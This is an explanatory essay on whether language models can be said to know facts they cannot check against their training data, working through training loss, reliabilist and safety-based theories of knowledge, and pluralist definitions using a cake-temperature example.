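# Whether a language model can know anything when it cannot check its training data

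## How a language model is trained, and what knowing and auditing mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by using the text so far to predict what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. If someone asks a chatbot how hot the oven should be for a cake, it will probably answer 350°F (about 177°C), the figure in most recipes. That answer is correct, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model *knows* it.

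The doubt arises because the model got the figure from its corpus, the body of text on which its developers trained it. It did not choose that text, and it has never baked anything. If most of the recipes had given 450°F, it would have answered 450°F just as fluently. The change from 350°F to 450°F is an example from *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how to implant false facts in language models. Some people think that a system that reliably gives true answers knows them, wherever it got them. Others think it depends on the kind of knowledge meant, and still others think a language model knows nothing at all. Much of the disagreement depends on what training does with a corpus and what people mean when they say that a model cannot audit it.

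### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Pietsch 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*); some current models have more than 200,000. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are called the output distribution, and most of them are close to zero. After the words "Bake the cake at", a model might give "350" a probability of 0.9 and "450" a probability of 0.1, if we treat each number as one token and ignore all other continuations.

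The distribution is not yet an answer. In a separate step, sampling, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds before the draw. The software divides every score z by T, so that the probability of token i becomes

p(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the odds of 350 against 450 stay at 9 to 1, so one answer in ten will be 450. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 81 to 1, and at T = 2 they fall to 3 to 1. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. The same model can therefore appear more or less certain depending on T, a setting that, as Pietsch notes, developers typically use only when generating text, not in training.

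Users often cannot set the temperature themselves. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that any temperature a user sets has no effect on this Claude model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes how vendors more widely are moving away from letting users control sampling. A person who reads "350°F" on a screen sees one draw from a distribution they usually cannot see.

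### What the training loss measures

The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. Developers start with a network whose parameters, or weights, are set randomly. These are the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. Developers feed the network text from the corpus and, at each position, compare its output distribution with the token that came next. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

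Now suppose the corpus contains 1,000 documents with the sentence about the cake. In 900 of them the number is 350 and in 100 it is 450. Let q be the probability that the model puts on 350, with the rest on 450. The average loss over the 1,000 documents is

L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

Its slope is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.9, where the loss is lowest. Pietsch derives the same result for any two-way split, showing that the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the relative frequency in the training data. A lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026) extends this to any number of possible continuations. For a fixed context, the best predictor is the table of how often each continuation followed that context in the data. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls this table the empirical next-token distribution.

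It helps to put numbers to it, with the counts as given and with the counts swapped.

| Probability on 350 (q) | Loss if 900 documents give 350 | Loss if 100 documents give 350 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.146 | 0.470 |
| 0.10 | 2.083 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 4.146 |

In the middle column, a model that puts 0.99 on the correct temperature does worse than one that puts 0.9 on it. A model that was completely certain of the correct temperature would incur an infinite loss at the first document giving 450. The right-hand column has the same numbers in reverse order. At q = 0.5, the slope is −1.6 in one case and +1.6 in the other, so training pushes the model toward the false temperature as hard as toward the true one, and an engineer watching the loss fall would see the same curve. L includes the counts of documents giving each temperature, but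 not the fact that cakes bake at 350°F.

A language model trusts its data by construction, in the sense that the loss treats whatever token came next as the right answer. "Trust" here does not refer to an attitude the model has.

Real training is messier than the example. The context is everything that precedes the token, so a model can learn to put a high probability on 450 after "a common beginner's mistake is to bake cakes at" and a low one elsewhere. Hardly any prompt repeats a training context word for word, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. Since the same parameters serve all contexts, the model's probabilities need not match the frequencies in its training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) measured one such departure in favour of correct answers when the errors in the corpus were random, though mostly not when the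 errors followed a single rule. Still, the basic picture holds in actual models. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gave four existing models further training on facts that came in two conflicting versions. GPT-2 XL ended up with average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 on the two versions, and the other three split about as evenly. Without a conflict, the models put between 0.60 and 0.66 on the one version they had seen.

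Developers sometimes knowingly leave errors in training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of openly released models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes each token of a document as "a label for the context before it". About 10 trillion of the models' training tokens are synthetic (machine-generated), and the developers did not check most of this text, either by comparing mathematical solutions with reference answers or by running the code. They reason that "2+2=5" is one wrong label among many right ones, and that discarding every solution with a mistake would also discard thousands of tokens of sound steps. This argument is plausible when errors are scattered, but less reassuring when they agree, as in the hundred documents that give 450. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists the copying of factual errors from the corpus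 among the ordinary causes of false output, under the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

Training a language model to predict tokens does not show that it only matches frequencies. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the redescription fallacy, which is inferring "all it does is predict tokens" from "developers trained it to predict tokens". A loss function describes the objective a system was trained on, but what the system learned to do as a result is an empirical question. A network that has to predict text about ovens, sugar and heat may well have acquired some internal model of baking. The fact that the loss function does not measure truth is therefore a premise in the argument about whether a model can know anything, but it does not settle the argument.

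### What post-training changes

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner put it, cannot reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on chosen examples of requests and good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that this step uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. The arithmetic of the cake therefore applies here too, though the set of texts is much smaller and more carefully chosen. The objective then changes. People or other models rank responses, or a program grades them (by running the code, say), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A grade can add information that the corpus did not contain.

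Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, another open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, less than one percent as much. The share is growing in some recent systems. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* had 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning after about 15 trillion of pretraining. There is some evidence that post-training leaves facts where pretraining stored them. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fed models pairs of sentences such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied internal states from the run on the true sentence into the run on the false one, and mapped where in the network this flipped the model's verdict on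 whether the sentence was true. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, although the later model had also developed new representations. The leading models are far larger, so the result may not fully carry over to them.

Post-training does change what the model's probabilities mean. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that works from scores. Before it, the probabilities on multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were correct; afterwards they matched less well. Post-training also reduces some errors that come from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A probability of 0.9 from a finished assistant therefore no longer represents a count of documents, and the description "trusts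 its data by construction" fits pretraining exactly but the finished assistant only roughly.

### Knowledge and justification

Philosophers writing about knowledge usually mean knowledge *that* something is so, as opposed to a skill such as baking. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief. A person knows that cakes bake at 350°F if it is true, she believes it, and she has a justification that makes her belief well founded and not a lucky guess. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace the idea that knowledge requires more than truth back to Plato and try to adapt the analysis to language models. On their version, the statement must be true, the model must give it high confidence relative to rival answers, and the model or its inference must be interpretable enough to yield a rationale. A probability of 0.9 on 350 would count as high confidence.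 A rationale is harder to obtain, and they leave open which ways of producing one are valid.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Fierro and colleagues retell a well-known counterexample from Roderick Chisholm. John looks across a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is a sheep out of sight behind it. John's belief is true and justified by what he saw, yet few people would say he knows there is a sheep in the field.

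A model's correct answers could be accidental in the same way. Suppose an early cookbook was meant to give the wrong figure, 450, but the printer mistakenly set 350, which is correct, and every recipe in the corpus copied it. A model trained on those recipes would give the true answer with as much textual support as in the ordinary case, and its loss, output distribution and answer would be identical. Something would still be missing, because the corpus would be right only by accident.

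Philosophers also disagree about whether a believer must have access to what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that the justification must be available to the believer on reflection. Externalists allow it to lie in facts the believer has no access to, such as the reliability of the process that produced the belief (the view known as reliabilism). For example, a man who has never baked may remember that cakes go in at 350°F but have long forgotten where he read it. For an externalist, he may know this if he generally picks up such facts from decent sources and remembers them accurately. An internalist has to find something the man can bring to mind now, perhaps that his memory for such things has served him well, or else deny that he knows. Similarly, a model that cannot check its corpus may still know a good deal on an externalist view, provided the corpus and the training are in fact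 good. On an internalist view, the inability to check seems to threaten the model's knowledge directly, though internalists must then explain how much checking is enough, since nobody audits everything they have read.

### Four meanings of "cannot audit"

To audit a corpus is to check it for error. This requires a record of the corpus, information about its sources, and a standard of truth from outside the corpus. Even a perfect audit would not make a model infallible. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained on error-free text would still make false statements, particularly about arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus occur only once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But an audit would deal with errors in the text itself, as in the case of the cake. People who say that a language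 model cannot audit its corpus may mean that it lacks any one of four things, and a model can lack one without lacking the others.

They may mean that the model keeps no record of the corpus. Training leaves behind only parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* takes up 70 gigabytes, while the training data released with the family comes to 21.6 terabytes, roughly 300 times as much. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds at larger sizes, the K2-Horizon model can store only about 16 gigabytes, and the training data would have to be compressed more than a thousandfold to fit, which is not possible for text. Models do memorise some passages word for word, so they keep a fragmentary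 record. Developers could also give a model access to the missing documents. *K2-Horizon* built a search index over 994 million documents from its web corpus and used it to generate new training text, and a model could in principle query such an index.

Another complaint is that the model never saw where its texts came from. In standard pretraining, a line from a culinary textbook and a line from a joke page arrive as the same kind of tokens, and the model has to infer their origin from style and content unless the text names its author or publisher. This is a design choice. For *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address in front of it for most of the training, and a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average score of standard pretraining with 33 percent less data. They concluded from tests with scrambled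 addresses, which reveal nothing about the publisher, that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents of the same origin. Such grouping doesn't tell the model which sources to believe. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct method, which gives every document an identifier and trains the model to name the right one along with its answer. A model that can identify the page behind "350°F" has a source it could check, but it would still have to check it.

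The claim may also be that the model has no independent evidence. A person who doubts a recipe can bake one cake at 350°F and another at 450°F and compare them. A model in pretraining only gets more text, which is not always more evidence. If 900 cooks each tried 350°F and reported the result, their agreement is strong evidence, but if one cook tried it and 899 copied the figure, it is worth about as much as one report. The training loss is the same in both cases. Developers remove duplicate documents, but a copied fact can survive the filter if it is reworded, and so can a claim that a text-generating model has repeated in a thousand synthetic documents. Quality filters for web pages do not solve this problem either. In *K2-Horizon*, three automatic classifiers scored 7.75 billion web documents and the developers used the scores to build their training subsets, but a well-written page can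 score high and still give the wrong temperature. The lack of independent evidence is mainly a problem in pretraining, since graded tasks, search tools and laboratory instruments can all expose a model to something other than its corpus.

Finally, the point may be that the model learned its standards of judgement from the same texts. Suppose someone gives the model the whole corpus, labels every source, and asks it to find the errors. It would have to judge that a textbook is more reliable than an anonymous post, or that a cake at 450°F would burn outside before it set inside, and it learned to make both judgements from that corpus. This lack is the hardest to remove, because the model would judge any new evidence by the standards it already has. People also get standards from their upbringing, and they sometimes discover that their teachers were wrong, for example when a false belief conflicts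 with other things the same teachers taught them. A model could catch the 450°F error in the same way if the rest of its corpus contained enough accurate information about how cakes bake. If the textbooks, the chemistry and the oven reviews all repeated the error, the model would have no conflict to notice.

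## The view that reliable true answers amount to knowledge

An externalist can accept that a language model cannot check its training data in any of the four senses and still hold that it knows that cakes bake at 350°F. On this view, knowledge depends on how the answer is actually connected to the truth.

Externalists have described this connection in several ways, always as a condition on belief. For a model, the high confidence that Fierro and colleagues require can stand in for belief.

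### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that beliefs from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation seem unjustified, while those from perception, memory or good reasoning seem justified. Goldman proposed that the difference is reliability. In its simplest form, the principle is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. A process here is a type of operation, since a single event can't be right 80 percent of the time. Goldman left the required percentage vague but set it below 100, so a justified belief can be false.

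Goldman then amended the principle, because even perfect reasoning will yield falsehoods if the premises are false. A process that works on earlier beliefs must be conditionally reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The earlier beliefs must also be justified. Goldman held that knowledge requires the whole history of the process to be sound, not just its last stage.

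Gradient descent may be very good at extracting what a corpus mostly agrees on, but that makes it only conditionally reliable, because its results depend on the corpus being mostly true. Goldman's amendment doesn't strictly apply to the documents, since they are not the model's own earlier beliefs, but his reason for it does apply, which is that handling bad material well does not produce knowledge. An externalist who credits a model with knowledge is therefore making a claim about both the corpus and the training.

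The claim is plausible for the cake. Thousands of recipes give the temperature, many of their writers have baked the cake, and a model will get such questions right nearly every time. The claim is much less plausible for a town councillor's birthday that appears on only one web page. Kalai and colleagues' result on facts that occur only once implies a high error rate for such questions, and if the rate is high enough, even a correct answer is unjustified. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) likewise expects systems that work from text alone to do well where plentiful, stable text is a good guide to the facts, and badly on facts that are recent, obscure or dependent on measurement.

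On this view, the believer does not have to inspect anything. Goldman says he does not assume that a person with a justified belief can state the justification, or even "possesses" one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells his example of Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in the *New York Times* and has since forgotten where she read it. Her belief is still justified. If she had read the same thing in an untrustworthy publication, she might remember just as much today, but her belief would be unjustified, or at least much less justified. Oddly, the same reasoning implies that two language models with identical parameters could differ in what they know, if one learned from tested recipes and the other from copies of a misprint that happened to be right.

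Goldman considered also requiring the believer to think the process is reliable. He rejected this requirement, partly because he thought that animals and young children surely have justified beliefs, though they have no views about where their beliefs come from.

### Sensitivity and safety

Other externalists dropped justification and looked at what the believer would have believed if things had been different. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a reprint from his book of 1981, gives four conditions for a person S to know that p:

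1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

The third is the sensitivity condition. To apply it, we imagine a situation in which p is false but which is otherwise as much like the actual one as possible, and ask whether S would still believe p. The fourth covers nearby situations in which p is still true but something else has changed, so S's actually having a true belief isn't enough to meet it. In the more careful version, S must use the same method in all the situations we consider.

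Suppose cakes needed 450°F. Cooks who tried 350°F would have found their cakes raw and written 450 in their recipes, developers would have trained the model on those recipes, and the model would answer 450. So its actual answer is sensitive to the truth, through many cooks it could not name. Whether the same holds for the councillor's birthday depends on how the model got the date. If it guessed correctly, it would have made the same guess had she been born on another day, so its answer is not sensitive to the truth. But if it memorised the one page, and whoever wrote that page copied the date from the town register, then the model would have given a different answer had her birthday been different.

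Sensitivity is hardest to satisfy for facts that change. Suppose a mayor narrowly won re-election last week, and a model whose training ended in the spring correctly names her as mayor. If she had lost, the model would have given the same name. Reynolds notes more generally that once training ends, later changes in the world cannot affect the model's output unless someone connects it to a search tool or another live source.

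The safety condition reverses the direction of the test. It asks whether the believer could easily have been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, sets out three versions:

- Ernest Sosa: if S were to believe p, p would be true.
- Timothy Williamson: if one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.
- Duncan Pritchard: in most nearby possible situations where S forms the belief in the same way, and in all of the very close ones, the belief is still true.

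The reliability condition excludes cases like Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. A woman looks at a clock at noon and it shows twelve, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She is right about the time, but she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes sooner.

The cake answer looks safe, because a misprint in one recipe would make almost no difference to the model. The birthday is less secure, since a typist's slip on the single page would have given the model a false date. Strictly, though, the birthday belief passes Sosa's version of safety. The councillor was born on 3 May, so whenever the model believes "3 May" it is right, and with the slip it would have believed something else, say "8 May". To rule the belief out, safety has to cover other propositions that the same method could have produced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this wider requirement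 with Pat, who draws cards with sentences on them from a hat and believes each sentence. Pat draws "oranges are fruits" but could as easily have drawn "America is a province of Australia", so the true belief isn't knowledge. Only the wider version is useful for arithmetic. Since 17 × 23 could not have been anything but 391, there is no situation in which to test sensitivity, but we can ask whether the same method would have gone wrong on 17 × 24.

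Sampling creates a difficulty that human believers do not have. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 350 and 0.1 to 450. At a temperature setting of 1, one answer in ten will be false, and a different random draw is about as close a possibility as there could be. If the belief is whatever the model prints, then the answer "350°F" is unsafe in the wider sense. Lowering the temperature setting toward zero would make it safe, but it would be strange if a model came to know something because someone changed a decoding parameter. An externalist would do better to identify the belief with the higher probability the model assigns to 350, which is the same from draw to draw.

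Neither condition requires an audit. Nozick held that a difference between two methods must be accessible to the person using them, but a model could presumably meet this requirement by telling recall from calculation, without vetting its sources. Williamson and Pritchard reject the requirement. One argument against it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the knower would need to be aware of her method, then of the method by which she identified it, and so on without end.

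### The clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour challenged this view with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day he comes to believe, without any accompanying image or feeling, that the President is in New York City, and he is right. BonJour thought it obvious that Norman's belief is unjustified, even though it comes from a perfectly reliable process. In *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, Hauptli (2013) quotes BonJour's description of externalism, according to which the believer need not have "any cognitive grasp at all" of the reason the belief is likely to be true.

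A model that answers "350°F" from its parameters is in a similar position. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) concludes that models come close to reliabilist justification but lack reflective justification, which Hila thinks is the kind that produces knowledge.

Reliabilists have several replies to the case of Norman, but not all of them help a language model. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, and judge a belief by which list its source is on. Clairvoyance resembles other powers on the unreliable list, so we refuse to credit Norman. This explains our reaction, but it makes the verdict on a chatbot depend on what the person judging thinks of chatbots. Jack Lyons requires that a belief not based on inference come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints together, whereas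 Norman's power seems to have come from nowhere. A pretrained network might meet this requirement, since its architecture could serve as the innate constraints. Juan Comesaña's version of reliabilism also requires the believer to have some evidence and base the belief on it, and Norman has none. A model that quotes a retrieved page would meet this requirement better than one that answers from its parameters.

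The most useful reply for a language model relies on defeat, the loss of justification through contrary evidence. Goldman describes Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are not real. Jones has every reason to trust them but goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. His beliefs come from a reliable process but are unjustified because he ignores evidence he has. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. He had in mind processes such as recalling evidence already acquired and working out what it implies, not gathering new evidence, which is what an audit of the training corpus would involve.

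Unlike Norman, a current model has evidence about its own abilities, since its training data contains much writing about what chatbots get right and wrong. If it has learned that models often invent references but still gives a reference without hesitation, it resembles Jones, even when the reference is real. It has no comparable evidence against its answer about the cake. The defeat condition therefore allows the model to know the answer about the cake but not the reference, which seems right, and neither verdict depends on the model's inability to check its training data.

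This has not ended the dispute. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several of the standard replies fail and proposes a more specific kind of defeat in their place. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, thinks that BonJour's arguments do not seriously threaten externalism because they depend on a questionable idea of what makes a believer rational and responsible. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a believer must be able to answer for a belief. Anyone who thinks so will side with BonJour, whatever the reliability figures are.

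### Which process to rate

The generality problem is more damaging, I think most reliabilists would concede, because it arises inside the theory.

 

Every belief results from one particular chain of events, but only types of process have success rates, and any chain belongs to many types. In an example from Conee and Feldman (1998), Smith looks out of the window and sees a maple tree. The chain of events that produces his belief is an instance of vision, of perception, and of seeing a maple on a sunny afternoon, and each of these types may have a different success rate.

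Suppose testers give a model 1,000 varied questions, and it correctly answers one about the dose of a rarely prescribed drug.

| Description of the process | Answers | Correct | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on any question | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| The model on medicine | 200 | 172 | 86% |
| The model on rarely prescribed drugs | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| The model on this question in this wording, asked 20 times | 20 | 20 | 100% |

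If justification requires 90 percent reliability, the answer is justified under the first and last descriptions but not under the two between them, even though the model and the answer are the same in every row.

Reliabilists have proposed rules for choosing a description, and the rules give different results on this example. Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant processes are content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs on any subject. This excludes "the model on medicine" and everything narrower, so the figure is 95 percent. James Beebe's rule is to use the broadest class that cannot be divided into parts with different success rates. The full set of questions can be divided, because the model gets 97 percent of the non-medical questions right and 86 percent of the medical ones. The medical questions divide again, into 60 percent for rarely prescribed drugs and about 95 percent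 for the rest. If we stop there, the figure is 60 percent. But a model with its temperature near zero gives practically the same answer every time, so each question about these drugs forms its own class, with a success rate of 100 percent or 0, and "reliable" then just means "true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson raised this objection to Beebe's rule in general, and a near-deterministic machine is a clear instance of it.

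Olsson prefers to ask how ordinary people classify the ways beliefs are formed, since there is evidence that they largely agree. They may agree about vision and memory, but there is probably no settled common-sense way yet to classify what a chatbot does. Goldman has more recently answered that we can often see that a process is reliable without being able to specify it. For example, Geraldine sinks more than 80 percent of her basketball shots, and a friend who watches can tell that she has a reliable technique without describing it. But Geraldine takes roughly the same shot each time, whereas the 1,000 questions vary, and the disagreement is about which of them resemble the one at hand.

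Reynolds offers a more practical criterion, which is to describe the process by the records, tools and checks that actually constrain the answer, fix that description before looking at the results, and keep it only if it predicts performance on new cases. A broader description, such as "reliable on medical questions", encourages people to assume that a system's record on questions answerable from published guidelines also applies to questions that need a measurement from the patient. Under this criterion, experiments can inform a choice that was previously philosophical, though Reynolds has so far tried the comparison only on simulated data. The criterion also suggests using the 60 percent figure for the drug, because a thin written record is a feature of the process that one could identify in advance.

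The philosopher Matthew Frise pointed out that reliability can also change with time, using the example of weather forecasts, which are better now than they were twenty years ago. A model with fixed parameters becomes less reliable every year about who holds which office, although nothing inside it has changed. A reliabilist therefore has to say which date to use when judging its reliability.

### Errors that agree with one another

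The 60 percent in the table might come from scattered gaps in the record, but it might also come from a consistent error. Imagine 100 facts about baking and 100 about rarely prescribed drugs, and suppose that for every fact, 95 percent of the documents agree and 5 percent dissent. On baking, the majority is always right. On the drugs, a widely copied manual applied the same wrong conversion to 40 of the doses, so the majority is wrong 40 times. A model that matches these frequencies will put 0.95 on its preferred answer to all 200 questions, and its average loss will be about 0.20 on both subjects. It will be right about baking every time and about the drugs 60 times in 100, with no difference in its probabilities or its loss to mark the bad subject. (Other texts in the corpus might conflict with the wrong doses, but here we are assuming that none do.)

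An externalist can accept this result. The model has no knowledge of the 40 false doses, since they are false, and probably none of the 60 true ones, since they come from an unreliable process. The model cannot tell whether it knows them, but this is consistent with Goldman's view. He held that a person can know something without knowing that he knows it, and can be wrong about whether a belief is justified.

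In one sense, the model still did nothing wrong. In the human version of this case, which philosophers call the new evil demon problem, a demon gives people perceptions just like ours, but all of them are false. It seems harsh to call these people's beliefs unjustified when they have reasoned as well as we do. Some reliabilists answer that the victims are blameless but not justified, and Lyons adds that their inferences are still conditionally reliable, which has some value. The same could be said of a model trained on the bad manual. Reynolds gives the example of propaganda, which can affect a model as lastingly as a body of careful measurements, even though persuasion and party discipline shaped it. For the model to inherit support for its answers, its sources must have been corrected against the facts, and the effects of those corrections must have survived training.

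### Answers that are right by luck

In the misprinted cookbook case, a printer's error changed the wrong temperature to the right one. This is a different problem because the model's answer is true. The answer is also justified on Goldman's theory if we judge the model's reliability on baking in general. But it still looks like a Gettier case, much like Russell's clock. Goldman allowed for such cases by saying that a justified true belief may fail some further requirement for knowledge.

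Nozick's conditions supply one. The model's belief fails the sensitivity condition because, if 350°F had been the wrong temperature, the slip would still have put 350 in the book and the model would still have believed it. It also fails the fourth condition because, without the slip, 350°F would still have been right but the model would have answered 450. Whether the answer is safe depends on the version of the safety condition. It passes Sosa's version, since 350°F is the right temperature in every nearby situation in which the model believes it is. It fails only the wider requirement, the one that excludes Pat's cards, because the same training could easily have produced the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F.

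Sosa later gave a different account, on which knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is correct because of the believer's competence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this to models that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly, and concludes that their outputs can be accurate without being apt. In the cookbook case, the model says 350 because it is skilled at finding what its texts agree on, but 350 is correct because of the printer's slip. In the ordinary case, the answer is correct because of the cooks' testing. Whether a believer can rely on other people's competence in this way is a question about testimony in general.

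Nozick discusses a case from Gilbert Harman that fits language models unusually well. A dictator is killed and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later all the media falsely deny it, and everyone believes the denial except one person who never hears it. Nozick is reluctant to say that this person knows the dictator is dead, because the person would have believed the denial after hearing it. Suppose that developers collected a model's training data after the first edition but before the denials. The model correctly states that the dictator is dead, but it would have stated the opposite if they had collected the data a day later. Under Nozick's fourth condition, the model does not know that the dictator is dead, because of false reports it never encountered. An externalist who finds this too strict must argue that the later collection date is not a nearby possibility.

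Luck of this sort is a limited problem for the externalist view. A model doesn't know the particular answers it gets right by luck, but it can still know the rest, just as people can learn the time from clocks even though some clocks have stopped. In the cake example, the externalist view requires only that the actual recipes trace back to people who baked at 350°F and wrote down what worked.

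## The view that the answer depends on the kind of knowledge

Pluralists think that "know" covers several relations between a system and a fact, and that a language model can stand in some of them but not others. Suppose two people hear about the model that learned "350°F" from the misprinted cookbook. One wants to bake a cake and says the model knows the temperature, since it gives the right one whenever anybody asks. The other says it doesn't, since it is right only because of a misprint. Pluralists think both people may be correct.

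### Five definitions and the platypus

Fierro and colleagues considered five definitions of knowledge, including a version of justified true belief that they adapted to language models. The other four come from philosophers who thought that the traditional analysis required too much, or the wrong thing. Under each definition, roughly, a model knows a true statement if it meets the condition in the right-hand column.

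| Definition | Philosopher behind it | Condition for a model |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | It has high confidence in the statement and in what follows from it |
| Justified true belief | The traditional analysis | It has high confidence in the statement, and someone can obtain a rationale |
| Knowledge as a basic state | Timothy Williamson | It has a component that stores knowledge, and the statement is in it |
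| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | Its confidence comes from sound ways of forming beliefs |
| Prediction | J. L. Austin | The statement helps it make correct predictions |

Williamson's entry looks odd because he denies that knowledge is belief with something added. If knowing is a state of its own, the natural question is whether a network can be in that state.

Fierro and colleagues tested their approach by asking Llama-3, a model that Meta released in 2024, about platypuses. Its answers failed the true-belief definition but passed the justified-true-belief and prediction definitions. Llama-3 is old by now, and its score matters less than this pattern, which at first seems impossible because anyone who has a justified true belief must have a true belief.

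This is because "belief" means more in the top row of the table than in the row below it. A theory that drops justification has to exclude lucky guesses in some other way, and the true-belief definition does so by requiring a belief to fit with its consequences. Suppose a model gives 350°F as the temperature for baking a cake but, in another conversation, outputs that an oven at 350°F is too cool for baking anything. The model is confident of a true statement and might even offer a decent rationale for it, but it does not believe the statement in this stricter sense, so it does not know it under the true-belief definition.

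The definitions therefore cannot be ranked from weak to strong, and a model that passes a demanding-looking test may still fail the simpler ones. People also fall short of the strict notion of belief. Many adults know that a platypus is a mammal and that it lays eggs, yet will still agree that mammals don't lay eggs. Since every statement has endless consequences, a tester has to choose a few, and whether a model fails may depend on that choice.

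A tester can at least check consistency without seeing the corpus, but this doesn't protect against an error that every text in the corpus repeats. Only the requirement that knowledge be true would then stop the error from counting as knowledge, and somebody else has to check whether that requirement is met.

### What philosophers and computer scientists said

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54 percent said that models do not know anything and 11 percent said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent saying yes. About a third of each group gave neither answer. Both groups were more favourable when asked whether a language model could know something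 in principle.

With so few respondents, the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points or more, so the computer scientists' even split might really be a modest majority either way. The gap between the professions is less likely to be due to chance, but it may reflect different uses of the word "know" rather than disagreement about what the models do. A computer scientist who says that a model "knows" a fact often means that it answers the question correctly, while a philosopher is more likely to require belief and justification as well.

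The answers date from 2024 and concern the models of that time. There seems to be no newer survey of both professions on the same question. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest, but it is about intelligence, and people can call a system intelligent and deny that it knows anything, or the reverse. The shift between "do they know?" and "could they know?" suggests that some respondents objected to the systems they had seen and not to the idea of a machine that knows. Those respondents might answer differently today, while respondents who think that knowledge requires a mind would have less reason to change their answers.

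### Abilities and models of the world

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) start from the observation that people usually judge whether someone knows something by what she can do with it. They argue that a language model has instrumental knowledge if it gives suitable and mostly true answers to a wide enough range of prompts. Instrumental knowledge is knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. They contrast it with worldly knowledge, the ordinary human kind, which requires the knower to use a model of the world to grasp what the proposition is about.

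A world model in this sense is a representation that preserves the structure of some real process, including what causes what. For example, a person can know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball without having read it anywhere, because she can imagine the box tipping.

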